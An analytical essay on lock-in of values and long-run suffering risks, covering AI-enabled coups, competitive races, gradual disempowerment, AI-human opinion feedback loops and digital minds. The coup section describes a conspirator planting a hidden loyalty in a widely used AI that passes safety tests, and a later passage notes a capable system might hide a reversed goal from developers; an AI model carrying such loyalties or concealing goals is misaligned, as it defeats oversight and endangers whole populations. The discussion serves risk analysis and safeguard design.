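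MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose the future will be either good (+1) or bad (−1), with equal chances. The variance would fall by about a third if the odds moved from 50–50 to 79–21 in either direction. On this estimate, most of the uncertainty would remain at the end of the century.

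The figure is MacAskill's judgement, based on the mechanisms above, how often people have tried to entrench themselves, and forecasts on the website Metaculus of a 77% chance that AGI arrives by 2045 and a 90% chance that it arrives by 2100. The forecasts imply a 23% chance that AGI arrives after 2045 or never. A later date would leave less of the century for lock-in, but it wouldn't affect the argument that AGI makes lock-in feasible.

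### Seizing power with AI

*Stable totalitarianism* points out that to lock in its power, a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing this. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse.

Since 2025, researchers have paid more attention to how a small group could use AI to get past the early obstacles. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger to prepare for, alongside takeover by AI itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger in detail and identifies three risks, as summarised in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025).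 Developers could make AI systems loyal to a leader personally, whereas soldiers and officials are supposed to serve institutions. Someone could hide a loyalty in a system undetected. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

*Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, describes how an AI system secretly loyal to a conspirator might lead to lock-in. The conspirator tampers with the training of a widely used system, which passes its safety tests because the loyalty affects its behaviour only in certain political situations. Once the system is running important infrastructure, the conspirator uses it to seize control of the state, and then uses AI surveillance to make organised opposition nearly impossible. In experiments, researchers have given language models hidden objectives that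 are hard to detect in normal use. According to the post, there has been little empirical work on the rest of this scenario. The post also considers a war between great powers that leaves one state in control of the world, and the slower decay of democracies.

A group might come to rule without a coup. If superintelligence soon did 99% of the world's work, the board of the project that built it would decide whose orders it followed. MacAskill argues that such a project could become something like a world government, whether or not anyone intended it.

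### Safeguards and the lock-in paradox

Many of the proposed safeguards are meant to ensure that anyone seizing power would still need other people's cooperation. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, so MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Developers would test the systems for hidden loyalties, and security rules would limit even senior executives' access to them. Governments could buy military AI from several companies and have more than one branch oversee it. Citizens could have their own AI advisers, and communication tools that are hard for a government to censor.

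Keeping a human in charge of each important decision may be less safe than it sounds. *Here Are The Pathways* cites evidence that people in this position tend to defer to the machine.

Other proposals aim to stop any one country from gaining control. The chip supply chain already depends on components and machines made in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. MacAskill thinks these and other democracies could gain bargaining power by building more data centres and chip factories. Governments could also agree to delay large claims on resources in space, so that the first country to get there couldn't turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

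He also recommends that important new laws should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed something similar when he wrote to James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

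But a world with no strong institutions might be unable to stop the first group that tried to take it over. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox: we may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values out permanently. They suggest institutions that resist every source of change except those that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. Building these institutions might require some of the methods a tyrant would use.

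Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates this danger. An authority strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to make humanity spend centuries reflecting, could also impose its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than under open competition.

MacAskill acknowledged a similar difficulty in an interview with Wiblin (2026). He and his colleagues had designed an international project to build AGI, and some readers thought it an ideal setting for a power grab. MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension", but thought the likely alternative, a project run by the United States alone, was more worrying. Five democracies are less likely to all become authoritarian than one is. If each had a 20% chance of doing so and the chances were independent, all five would become authoritarian in about 1 in 3,000 cases. The real risk would be higher, because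 the same technology would tempt leaders in every member country. But the members would share an interest in writing rules that stopped their AI from helping any of them stage a coup.

A more modest approach is to gain time in short periods. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that the leading country in AI could pause development for a month and extend the pause if needed. After building human-level AI, it could invite every country to a one-month convention to write a constitution, perhaps one that lasts only a year before they negotiate again. "Viatopia" is his word for a society on track to reach one of the best futures, whatever that turns out to be. The method resembles lock-in escape velocity, with each short period used to secure a longer one. In a reply to the post, Jacob Watts pointed out that conventions setting rules for longer and longer periods could gradually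 lead to lock-in. An expiry date helps only if people can still refuse to renew, and a government with an AGI to enforce its laws could make that very difficult.

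## Lock-in that nobody chooses

A bad state can also last without a founder or a constitution. The society of compulsory electric shocks survives even though every citizen hates its rules. That example is contrived, but ordinary competition can trap people in much the same way.

### Races to the bottom

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly profit by $1. If they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. The table shows one farmer's monthly profit.

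| Other farms without filters | Her profit if she filters | Her profit if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | $700 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $599 |
| All 999 | −$299 | $0 |

All the farmers would be better off if everyone filtered ($700 each) than if nobody did ($0), but each farmer earns $299 more a month without a filter, whatever the others do. A voluntary pact is unlikely to hold, because each farmer does best if everyone else signs it and she doesn't.

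Firm owners who pity their workers could be in the same position. Each might prefer a world where all workers get enough rest, but the first to allow it would lose customers to competitors.

A government could solve the farmers' problem by fining polluters $300, which would make filtering slightly more profitable in every row. Nobody can impose such a fine on countries. Sotala and Gloor repeat Alexander's example of every country halving its military and spending the savings on infrastructure. Nearly everyone would welcome this, but no country has a reason to go first.

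Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have kept such races from destroying everything people value, and that technology will weaken all three. For example, employers can't make people work 24 hours a day for long because people need sleep, but an emulated brain might not.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that competition could eliminate things like play, art and humour, which people value but which may not help anyone compete. If minds that do nothing but work leave more successors, they will gradually replace the others, even if their advantage is small. Suppose minds compete for a fixed number of places, and half of them start with a habit of taking time off, which leaves them with 1% fewer successors than the others in each generation. After 100 generations, 27% of minds still have the habit, and after 1,000, about 1 in 23,000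 do.

Robin Hanson expects competition to make people poor as well. In a passage quoted in *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze*, he argues that incomes have risen only because the economy has grown faster than the population. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, which seems impossible in a galaxy with 10^70 atoms. Groups that have many children will grow faster than the economy. Hanson concludes that unless strong central controls prevent this, most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence.

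### Would the winners be miserable?

Poor and overworked people aren't necessarily unhappy. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson predicts a world of brain emulations that work most of the time but are generally happy. Sotala and Gloor object that this outcome depends on a lucky match between what makes workers productive and what makes them happy. They cite Bostrom's point that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive in some conditions. Competition would then favour unhappy workers, even if every employer regretted it.

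Sotala and Gloor also give a more general reason for pessimism. Many things have to go right for a life to go well, so if competition pushes civilisation in directions unrelated to welfare, most of the changes will probably be bad. This is a better argument for expecting lost happiness than suffering, since competition could also produce minds that feel little or nothing. They cite contrary evidence from a study of slum-dwellers, who were more satisfied with their lives than one might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son and was glad about her marriage. But the study dealt mainly with life satisfaction, which can be high even when people often feel bad.

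*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, says he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and suggests assuming they are 95% selfish instead. In the fish farm example, a farmer who filters loses $299 but adds $999 to the others' profits. She will filter if she values a dollar of someone else's profit at 30 cents or more. If she values it at only 5 cents, she will filter as long as the filter costs less than about $51. A little kindness can prevent a race to the bottom when the sacrifice is small. It helps less over many generations if the kind farmers go bankrupt and the selfish ones buy their farms.

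Competition might also stop affecting values. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* considers a future in which AI systems are equally good at gaining money and power whatever their final goals are. A kind owner's systems could then compete as well as a cruel owner's, and the kind owner could spend her wealth on other people's happiness once the competition was over. The paper suggests that if people also became immortal and had no major technologies left to invent, the world's values might become stable without anyone planning it. The values that became permanent could be good or bad.

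While competition continues, people can still reverse its effects by agreeing on rules and enforcing them. Bostrom thought that under some conditions only globally coordinated control of evolution would work, which in practice means a singleton or something close to one. Commenting on Alexander's essay in *Earth A Status Report*, Hanson warns that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust cure for "system rot and suicide", and a world government would have no competitors. A singleton could therefore end a race to the bottom but leave everyone stuck with something worse.

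### Scattering into space

Coordination may become impossible once people spread far enough apart. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a lock-in event in which many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions, and nothing like a singleton can ever form afterward.

Distance alone could lock in suffering. If a colony 1,000 light-years away begins to torture its workers, the news takes 1,000 years to reach us. A rescue fleet travelling at half the speed of light needs another 2,000 years to arrive. For colonies in distant galaxies, the expansion of the universe could eventually make contact impossible.

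This kind of lock-in makes disunity permanent, but it doesn't determine whether lives are good or bad. Having many separate colonies could lower the risk of pan-generational net suffering. Suppose there are 100 equally large colonies, each with an independent 30% chance of going badly, and a colony that goes badly has as much net suffering as one that goes well has net happiness. The total is then negative only if more than half go badly, and the chance of that is below 1 in 10,000. A single civilisation with the same odds would have a 30% chance of a negative total. But if each colony has a 60% chance of going badly, having 100 colonies instead of one civilisation raises the risk from 60% to about 97%.

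The colonies' fates would probably be correlated. The colonies would start with similar technology and perhaps similar AI systems, and the groups that spent the least on comfort might settle the most planets. In a 2018 paper on space colonisation and suffering risks, Émile Torres also expects colonies to fight, because no government could police settlements so far apart and each would have reason to attack before its neighbours did.

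People might also send out living things that can't coordinate at all. In directed panspermia, they would deliberately seed lifeless planets with microbes in the hope that complex life will evolve. Gary O'Brien considers the wild-animal suffering that could follow a strong reason not to do it. On Earth, animals appeared roughly three billion years after the first microbes. If animals on a seeded planet also had far more young than could survive, most of their lives might be bad for the reasons given earlier, and the ecosystem could last for hundreds of millions of years without anyone maintaining it. This affects the balance of good and bad lives only if animals count. Settlers who brought animals to a planet made habitable for humans could produce the same result much sooner.

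A later expedition could reach a seeded planet before animals evolved there, if anyone still knew where the microbes had gone and wanted to intervene. Independent colonies are harder to change because they can refuse advice and defend themselves. A singleton would have its best chance to control them before the first ships left, when it could stop the launches or put loyal AI systems on board. Hanson notes in *Earth A Status Report* that central rulers may not want to let people settle places that would be hard to control. Blocking settlement would prevent bad colonies, but it would also trap people at home under the rulers, even if the rulers were cruel.

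### Institutions that no longer need people

So far, governments and companies have needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve human interests in large part because of this need, and that AI could remove that need without a coup or rebellion. A company replaces its staff with AI systems because they are cheaper. The government then gets more of its tax revenue from AI firms and less from wages, so it has less reason to care what workers want. AI systems also produce more of the news and art, which affects what people ask of their leaders. Each change makes the others easier, and anyone who refuses to take part falls behind.

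Oil-rich states give some idea of how this might work. A ruler who can pay for an army by selling oil depends less on his subjects' consent than one who has to tax them. But Norway also has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests the order of events matters.

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people could keep their power after losing their jobs, because they would still have votes and could live on shares in AI companies or on public payments. Pensioners do little paid work today, and governments often treat them well. But pensioners can vote, and the government still depends on their children's labour. If nobody's labour mattered, people would keep their property and voting rights only as long as institutions were willing to respect them.

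Giving citizens their own AI advisers, one of the proposed safeguards against coups, might also work here if the main obstacle were ignorance. It would help less if everyone saw the danger but no country could slow down alone without losing out to the others, as with the fish farms.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds a mechanism in which governments focus so much on visible crises that they neglect long-term planning, lose the experts who could do it, and hand more decisions to AI until people can no longer judge those decisions. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls to a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly each problem makes the others worse, so they are weak evidence about real governments. The proposed remedies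 are more useful than the dates. Sahoo suggests protecting the budgets of institutions that prevent disasters and requiring humans to deliberate over some important decisions even if AI could make them faster.

People can reverse the process while institutions still need something from them, or while they can switch the systems off. Once neither is true, they would depend on the goodwill of whoever or whatever was in charge. A singleton controlled by its citizens could protect their role, because no competitors would force it to automate more of its government. But if a singleton had already stopped needing its citizens, they would have no other country to move to.

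Even a complete loss of power wouldn't make most lives bad. Pet dogs have almost no power, and many of them live well because their owners love them. Broiler chickens have no less power, but farmers gain by crowding them into sheds.

### Victims who can't protest

Farmers don't want to hurt their chickens. Sotala and Gloor cite a writer named West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy" and accept cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want. Sotala and Gloor also draw on psychologists and philosophers who trace such indifference to evolution. Human morality developed to help people cooperate within small groups, so we respond poorly to the suffering of large numbers and to harms that many people cause together.

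Neglect lasts longer when the victims can't object. Enslaved people rebelled, escaped and wrote books about what had happened to them. Farmed animals can do none of this, so they rely on humans to speak for them.

An industry that profits from neglect also has a strong reason to defend it. Suppose a ban on cages would cost 1,000 farms $100,000 a year each, while 100 million voters would each pay $2 a year to see the cages gone. The ban is worth $200 million a year to the voters and would cost the farms $100 million. But every farm owner will go to a meeting over $100,000, and hardly any voter will go over $2. Neither figure includes the animals' own interest.

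West expects efficiency to end much of this cruelty. If companies could grow meat from cells more cheaply than farmers could raise animals, consumers might abandon factory farming without changing their morals. Sotala and Gloor cite the Atlantic slave trade as a precedent. Traders shipped close to 12 million Africans across the ocean, and machines later reduced the demand for forced labour. But efficiency hasn't helped animals so far. Farmers slaughtered an estimated 68 billion land animals in 2012 and now slaughter at least 80 billion a year. West admits that the desire for efficiency could also cause new suffering, for example if the cheapest digital workers could feel pain.

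Moral neglect is easier to reverse than a colony's independence or the loss of human power, because the people responsible could stop whenever they chose. Cheap substitutes would weaken the industries, and better evidence about which minds can suffer might change public opinion. A singleton that cared about the victims could ban the practice everywhere, so no company could avoid the ban by moving abroad. But reform has often started in one country and spread to others. If a singleton shared the general indifference, there would be no other country where reform could start.

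### Beliefs that people and AI pass back and forth

People could go on believing something false, such as that some group of minds can't suffer, because they keep hearing their own opinion repeated. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied how this might happen with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models on what people write and prefer. People then learn from the models' answers, and later models learn from those people.

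Qiu and colleagues began with a mathematical model in which one AI and a group of people estimate an unknown number. Each person regularly takes a noisy measurement. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told the AI, so she counts her own evidence twice. The AI then includes her inflated confidence in what it reports to everyone else.

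Let *N* be the number of participants, including the AI. The AI gives people's beliefs a weight λ₁, and people give the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full. Each time old beliefs pass from the AI to the people and back, their influence is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the influence fades and everyone eventually finds the true value. If it is above 1, the influence grows exponentially, new measurements arrive too slowly to correct early errors, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people and one AI, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are only slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that people may give others' opinions less weight as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

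They then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert, but it got its opinions from the group. In each round, the simulated people consulted the expert and revised their opinions. The simulation covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the group's opinions converged near one end of the range. On whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, opinions were divided at first but stood at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 200 rounds.

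This shows that opinions can converge without new information, at least among copies of the same model told to trust an authority. The copies never received contrary evidence, so the result doesn't show whether their opinions would survive it. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing this in future simulations.

Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main tests used concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

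Diversity fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model, because most other influences would change gradually. At all three switches they could test, the trend in diversity turned downward. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a fall after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

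Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. We can also learn very little from a year of messages about whether a change is permanent. People who mention a narrower range of concepts may still disagree about them, and their interests could broaden again with the next model. In the mathematical model, false beliefs last forever because people never notice that the AI is repeating their own views, but real people can check facts, and AI systems can learn from sources other than human opinion.

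In the model, one way to weaken the loop is to divide people between AIs that don't learn from each other. If 100 people and a single AI give each other weights of 0.12, the product is 1.44 and they become certain of a falsehood. If the same people are split equally between two separate AIs, the product for each group is 0.72 and both groups find the truth. This assumes that people don't trust an AI more because fewer others use it. A singleton that gave everyone the same AI adviser would lose this protection. It could compensate by tracking which opinions originally came from the AI, but its officials would have to suspect that their own beliefs might be wrong.

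## Why most lives in a locked-in world might be bad, and why they might not

A locked-in world could be happy, since whatever preserves a cruel order could also preserve a kind one. The claim that most lives would be bad therefore needs a separate argument.

Sotala and Gloor describe several ways an advanced civilisation could cause suffering, and DiGiovanni discusses others. Nearly all of them could cause an astronomical amount of suffering because the populations would be so large. Causing more suffering than happiness is harder, whether we count lives or sum welfare.

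### Workers that feel pain

"Suffering subroutines" are parts of a larger AI system that suffer while they do its work. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour. For example, an animal that burns its paw learns to avoid fire. Sotala and Gloor reason that pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since it is the way that evolved. A superintelligence might need vast numbers of subordinate agents to control robots and solve problems. If agents that feel pain work better or use fewer resources, and the superintelligence doesn't care about suffering, it will build them that way. Humans evolved empathy partly because they needed each other's cooperation, which a superintelligence that ruled alone would not need.

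The workers might also enjoy their successes. Sotala and Gloor suggest why they might not, using a hypothesis by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson. She suggested that negative emotions prompt specific responses (fear makes us want to escape, anger makes us want to attack), while positive emotions prompt open-ended behaviour such as play, which builds skills, strength and friendships. A superintelligence running a command economy might have many uses for fear but little interest in workers who build up their own resources. Its workers could then have bad feelings and almost no good ones, and if they made up most of the population, most lives would be bad.

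Fredrickson's hypothesis is about human emotions, but pleasure can also be a simple reward, as when a dog gets a treat for sitting. Whether designing a worker to use few resources favours pain may depend on the job. If a worker succeeds on nine days out of ten and its designer wants success to feel 100 units better than failure, several designs would achieve this.

| Feeling on a good day | Feeling on a bad day | Amount of feeling over ten days | Balance over ten days |
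|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| +10 | −90 | 180 | 0 |
| +100 | 0 | 900 | +900 |

If feelings use up resources, as Ng assumed for animals, the most efficient design makes a worker that usually succeeds feel pain when it fails and nothing when it succeeds. A worker that fails on nine days out of ten, perhaps because it searches for new drugs, would instead feel pleasure when it succeeds and nothing when it fails. An economy of reliable, routine work would therefore be more worrying than one where most work fails. But if feelings use almost no resources, an owner who cared even slightly about the workers could give them 100 units of pleasure on every good day and get the same work out of them.

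The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds of this sort, motivated by "gradients of bliss", or differences between degrees of happiness. Nobody knows whether they are feasible. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* calls it very confusing why animals have both pleasure and pain, and doubts that our robot descendants would be altruistic enough to do without pain even if they could. According to DiGiovanni, this danger is unlikely by default if it is very easy to design workers that hardly suffer, but if it is hard, some of those in power won't make the effort.

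We also don't know which programs could feel anything. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent superintelligence would create huge numbers of suffering minds without trying. There might be few such minds if suffering requires a particular kind of model of oneself, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, and programs that feel nothing don't affect the balance of suffering and happiness.

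A superintelligence could care about happiness and still use workers that suffer. Bostrom estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for each second of delay in colonising space. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI that takes this figure literally and builds suffering robots because they can start colonising sooner. That could cause astronomical suffering, but the AI would accept it only for the sake of a larger number of happy lives, so the total would probably be positive. An AI that cares only about humans is more dangerous, because it would have no reason to make up for its workers' misery even if it kept a hundred of them for every happy human.

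Humans might mistreat digital minds even while trying to develop AI responsibly. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, tell the story of Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of human brains. Her makers tune her by trial and error for the equivalent of millions of years, including about a million in a state resembling dreams or psychosis. Then they test her in virtual environments without telling her. Bradley and Saad argue that standard methods of making AI safe, such as confinement, surveillance and changing a system's goals, could easily wrong a mind like hers. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible or even unlikely.

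Emma's development could be terrible and still have little effect on the balance. Suppose she suffers for a million years before she is useful, and then a billion copies of her each work happily for one year. The happy years outnumber the bad ones by a thousand to one. If the copies are unhappy, the balance is negative however gently her makers treated the original. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin point out that digital minds could soon vastly outnumber humans, and that fast hardware could fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. Both possibilities make the copies' welfare more important, but we can't infer from either whether it would be good or bad.

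### Simulated minds

Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer. For example, an AI studying human psychology might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them through various situations, and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilisations. DiGiovanni explains that such simulations could become common because detailed ones give better forecasts, which almost any civilisation could use, and that relieving the suffering would make the simulations less accurate.

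A faithful simulation has the same balance of good and bad lives as whatever it simulates. If most people today have good lives, a simulation of today's world adds more good lives than bad ones. But a researcher might mostly want to simulate wars, famines and collapsing states, because these are rare and hard to study in other ways. A simulation of evolution would include all the animals that die young, so most of the lives in it would probably be bad, even if their total welfare were positive.

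Simulations would have to be very numerous to determine whether suffering outweighs happiness across the whole future. Bostrom has argued that most minds could one day be simulated. But forecasters usually leave out details that don't affect the answer. We can predict how fast a herd will grow without simulating what each calf feels, and an AI trying to save computing power would leave out such details too. Researchers may also stop running simulations once they have learned what they wanted, whereas an economy needs workers for as long as it lasts. Simulations therefore seem less likely than labour to make most lives bad, unless people also want them for entertainment.

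### Goals that are almost right

An AI with goals completely unlike ours may have no reason to create minds, except as workers or in simulations. An AI that shares most of our values might fill the universe with minds. If it is wrong about what makes their lives good, it could repeat the mistake in every life it creates. Sotala and Gloor call this flawed realisation, adapting Bostrom's term, and argue that small changes to a recipe for utopia could produce far more suffering than completely alien goals would.

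Their historical example comes from Victorian London, where some people opposed giving women anaesthetics during childbirth because the drugs might cause improper sexual dreams. An AI that learned its values from the historical record might give too much weight to attitudes like this. The example shows how a respectable value can take priority over relieving pain. It doesn't show that most lives would be bad, because a civilisation without anaesthetics in childbirth could be happy in most other ways. For suffering to outweigh happiness, the flaw would have to spoil most of a typical life.

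A powerful AI could make most lives bad if its goal were accidentally reversed. DiGiovanni describes a low-stakes example, a bug at OpenAI reported in 2019. Researchers meant to train a language model to avoid responses that people rated poorly, but the bug trained it to produce them. A similar reversal in a powerful AI meant to maximise happiness minus suffering would make it maximise suffering minus happiness. Most possible goals ignore suffering, so most failures of alignment wouldn't produce an AI that aims to increase it. The risk comes from nearly succeeding at alignment, because the AI then can recognise suffering and has a goal that concerns it.

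A reversed goal is the danger described here that is most certain to cause more suffering than happiness if it happens, because the AI would devote all its resources to causing suffering. It also seems one of the least likely, because the mistake has to be very specific and survive testing. Developers can easily notice and fix a reversed goal in a weak model that writes offensive text, but a more capable system might hide its goal until they could no longer correct it.

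### Cruelty and punishment

Romans watched gladiators fight to the death, and many people today want criminals to suffer severely. Technology could remove some of the limits on such cruelty. Sotala and Gloor imagine prisoners whom the state keeps alive forever to torture them, and slaves whose wounds heal so that sadists can hurt them again.

Sadists may be more likely than others to gain great power, partly because sadism tends to occur with a talent for manipulation, as DiGiovanni notes. The wish to punish is far more common than sadism. It appears throughout history and is often stronger when the offender belongs to a hostile group. AI systems might acquire similar motives if training rewards those motives, or if the systems imitate vengeful behaviour in human writing.

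A minority of sadists and criminals could have enough victims to make up a majority of the population. In today's computer games, a player may kill thousands of characters. If 1% of people played games with 1,000 conscious characters each, there would be ten characters for every person. If most of those characters had bad lives, most lives would be bad. Total welfare might still be positive, because a character who exists for an hour suffers for far less time than a person lives. Game designers could also use characters that only appear to suffer, which most players would accept and many would prefer.

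Punishment could produce the opposite pattern. Suppose 99 people out of 100 live happily for 100 years, and the state tortures the other one for 10,000 years. Most of these lives are good, but together they contain 10,000 years of torture and only 9,900 happy years.

Sotala and Gloor also consider an AI that gives each living person a planet or galaxy to use without any rules. Some owners would almost certainly be cruel. Suppose 99 of every hundred owners each create a billion happy people, and the other simulates 200 billion victims. The victims then outnumber the happy people by about two to one. If the cruel owner simulates only a billion victims, the happy people outnumber them 99 to one. The number of cruel owners therefore matters less than how many minds each kind of owner wants to create.

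### Threats

Someone who is indifferent to suffering might still create it to put pressure on those who care about it. For example, an AI could threaten to create millions of minds in agony unless another AI gives it resources. If the other AI refuses, the first might carry out the threat so that others will believe it next time. DiGiovanni compares such conflicts to wars, which can happen even though both sides would have done better with a compromise.

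A threat could be carried out with horrific results and still leave more happiness than suffering. Suppose a kind civilisation is on course to produce 1,000 units of happiness, and a rival demands resources that would produce 100 of them. Threatening to create 150 units of suffering may be enough to make giving in look better than refusing. If the civilisation refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the total is still +850. If eight rivals make the same threat, and all carry it out after being refused, the total is −200. Threats are therefore most likely to lead to net suffering where there are many rivals, where demands are very large, or where a few of those making threats want the suffering itself.

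Rivals have less reason to threaten a civilisation that reliably refuses their demands. But the civilisation has to convince them in advance that it will refuse, and it may suffer terribly if they don't believe it.

### The power to make every life good

In 2003, Bostrom suggested that a civilisation able to colonise space on a massive scale could probably also provide conditions good enough to make life worth living, so we could assume that all its people would have good lives. Sotala and Gloor reply that a civilisation with this ability might not use it. They cite estimates that 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food went to waste. A ruler who doesn't care about his workers could easily have the technology to make them happy and not use it.

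West's view that people are "not evil, just lazy" is a reason to think they would use it, as long as the easiest methods don't involve suffering. If robots without feelings worked as well as robots with them, even slight kindness would end most cruelty, because people would lose little by choosing the robots without feelings. Suffering subroutines are the hardest case, because the pain itself might make them efficient.

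Sotala and Gloor worry that many things must go right for a life to go well. This idea is known as the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Jared Diamond used it to explain why humans have domesticated so few large animals, since a single trait, such as a bad temper, can rule out a species. If a good life had ten requirements, each with an independent 90% chance of being met, only about 35% of lives would be good.

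But a life usually doesn't become bad because one thing is missing. A woman with a dull job can be happy if she likes her neighbours and enjoys playing football. Someone designing a world to make people happy also wouldn't leave the requirements to chance. The principle is more convincing for futures that result from competition, where nobody chooses the conditions. DiGiovanni makes the related point that utopia may need many things to go right, while a massive increase in suffering is a relatively simple condition. But many ordinary good futures lie between those extremes.

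Psychology gives a further reason for pessimism. In their 2001 review *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Roy Baumeister and colleagues concluded that bad experiences affect people more than good ones do. Research cited by Sotala and Gloor also found that people on average never fully recover their earlier wellbeing after becoming disabled, being widowed or getting divorced, while the benefits of marriage or a new job fade almost completely. If future lives contained equal numbers of good and bad events, this asymmetry would favour suffering. However, Baumeister and colleagues acknowledged that enough good events can make up for the bad ones, and a rich civilisation could provide many more good events. Emulations of human brains would probably inherit our tendency to dwell on bad events, but the designers of other digital minds could leave it out.

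### If pleasure and pain cost the same energy

These arguments are all about minds that exist for some purpose besides feeling, such as workers, players and prisoners. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman (2012) considered what would happen if some people built computers solely to feel as much as possible. He called hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and hardware that produces the most pain "dolorium". Such hardware could be so much more efficient than ordinary brains that it would determine the overall balance of happiness and suffering even if a civilisation spent only a small share of its energy on it.

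Let *H* be the pleasure that a unit of energy produces in hedonium, and *D* the pain that it produces in dolorium. If a civilisation uses *x* units of energy on hedonium and *y* on dolorium, the net pleasure is roughly *Hx* − *Dy*. Shulman's default expectation was that *H* = *D*, because pleasure and pain place similar demands on memory, decision-making and conscious reflection. In animals, the worst pains may be stronger than the best pleasures, but he attributed this to evolution, since a deadly injury reduces an animal's expected offspring far more than a single mating increases them. Hedonium could be designed without that imbalance.

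If *H* = *D*, the total is positive whenever people make noticeably more hedonium than dolorium. Shulman thought fairly weak benevolence would be enough for this, or even some people's wish to turn themselves into hedonium.

The table shows a hypothetical civilisation with a million units of energy, most of which goes to ordinary minds that are slightly miserable. Each unit spent on them produces one unit of suffering. Unless otherwise noted, each unit spent on optimised hardware produces a million units of pleasure or pain. The last four columns are in millions.

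| How the civilisation uses its energy | Pleasure in hedonium | Pain in dolorium | Ordinary suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units on hedonium, 100 on dolorium | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | +899 |
| 510 on hedonium, 490 on dolorium | 510 | 490 | 1 | +19 |
| 510 and 490, but pain is 5% more energy-efficient | 510 | 514.5 | 1 | −5.5 |
| 1,000 and 100, but optimised hardware produces only 100 units of feeling per unit of energy | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | −0.9 |
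| Nothing on either | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If 510 units go to hedonium and 490 to dolorium, this very slight preference for pleasure creates enough happiness to outweigh the misery of every ordinary mind. But the result reverses if *D* is 5% higher than *H*. If people make ten times as much hedonium as dolorium, pain has to be about ten times as energy-efficient as pleasure to reverse it. The weaker the preference for pleasure, the closer *H* and *D* must be for that preference to decide the outcome.

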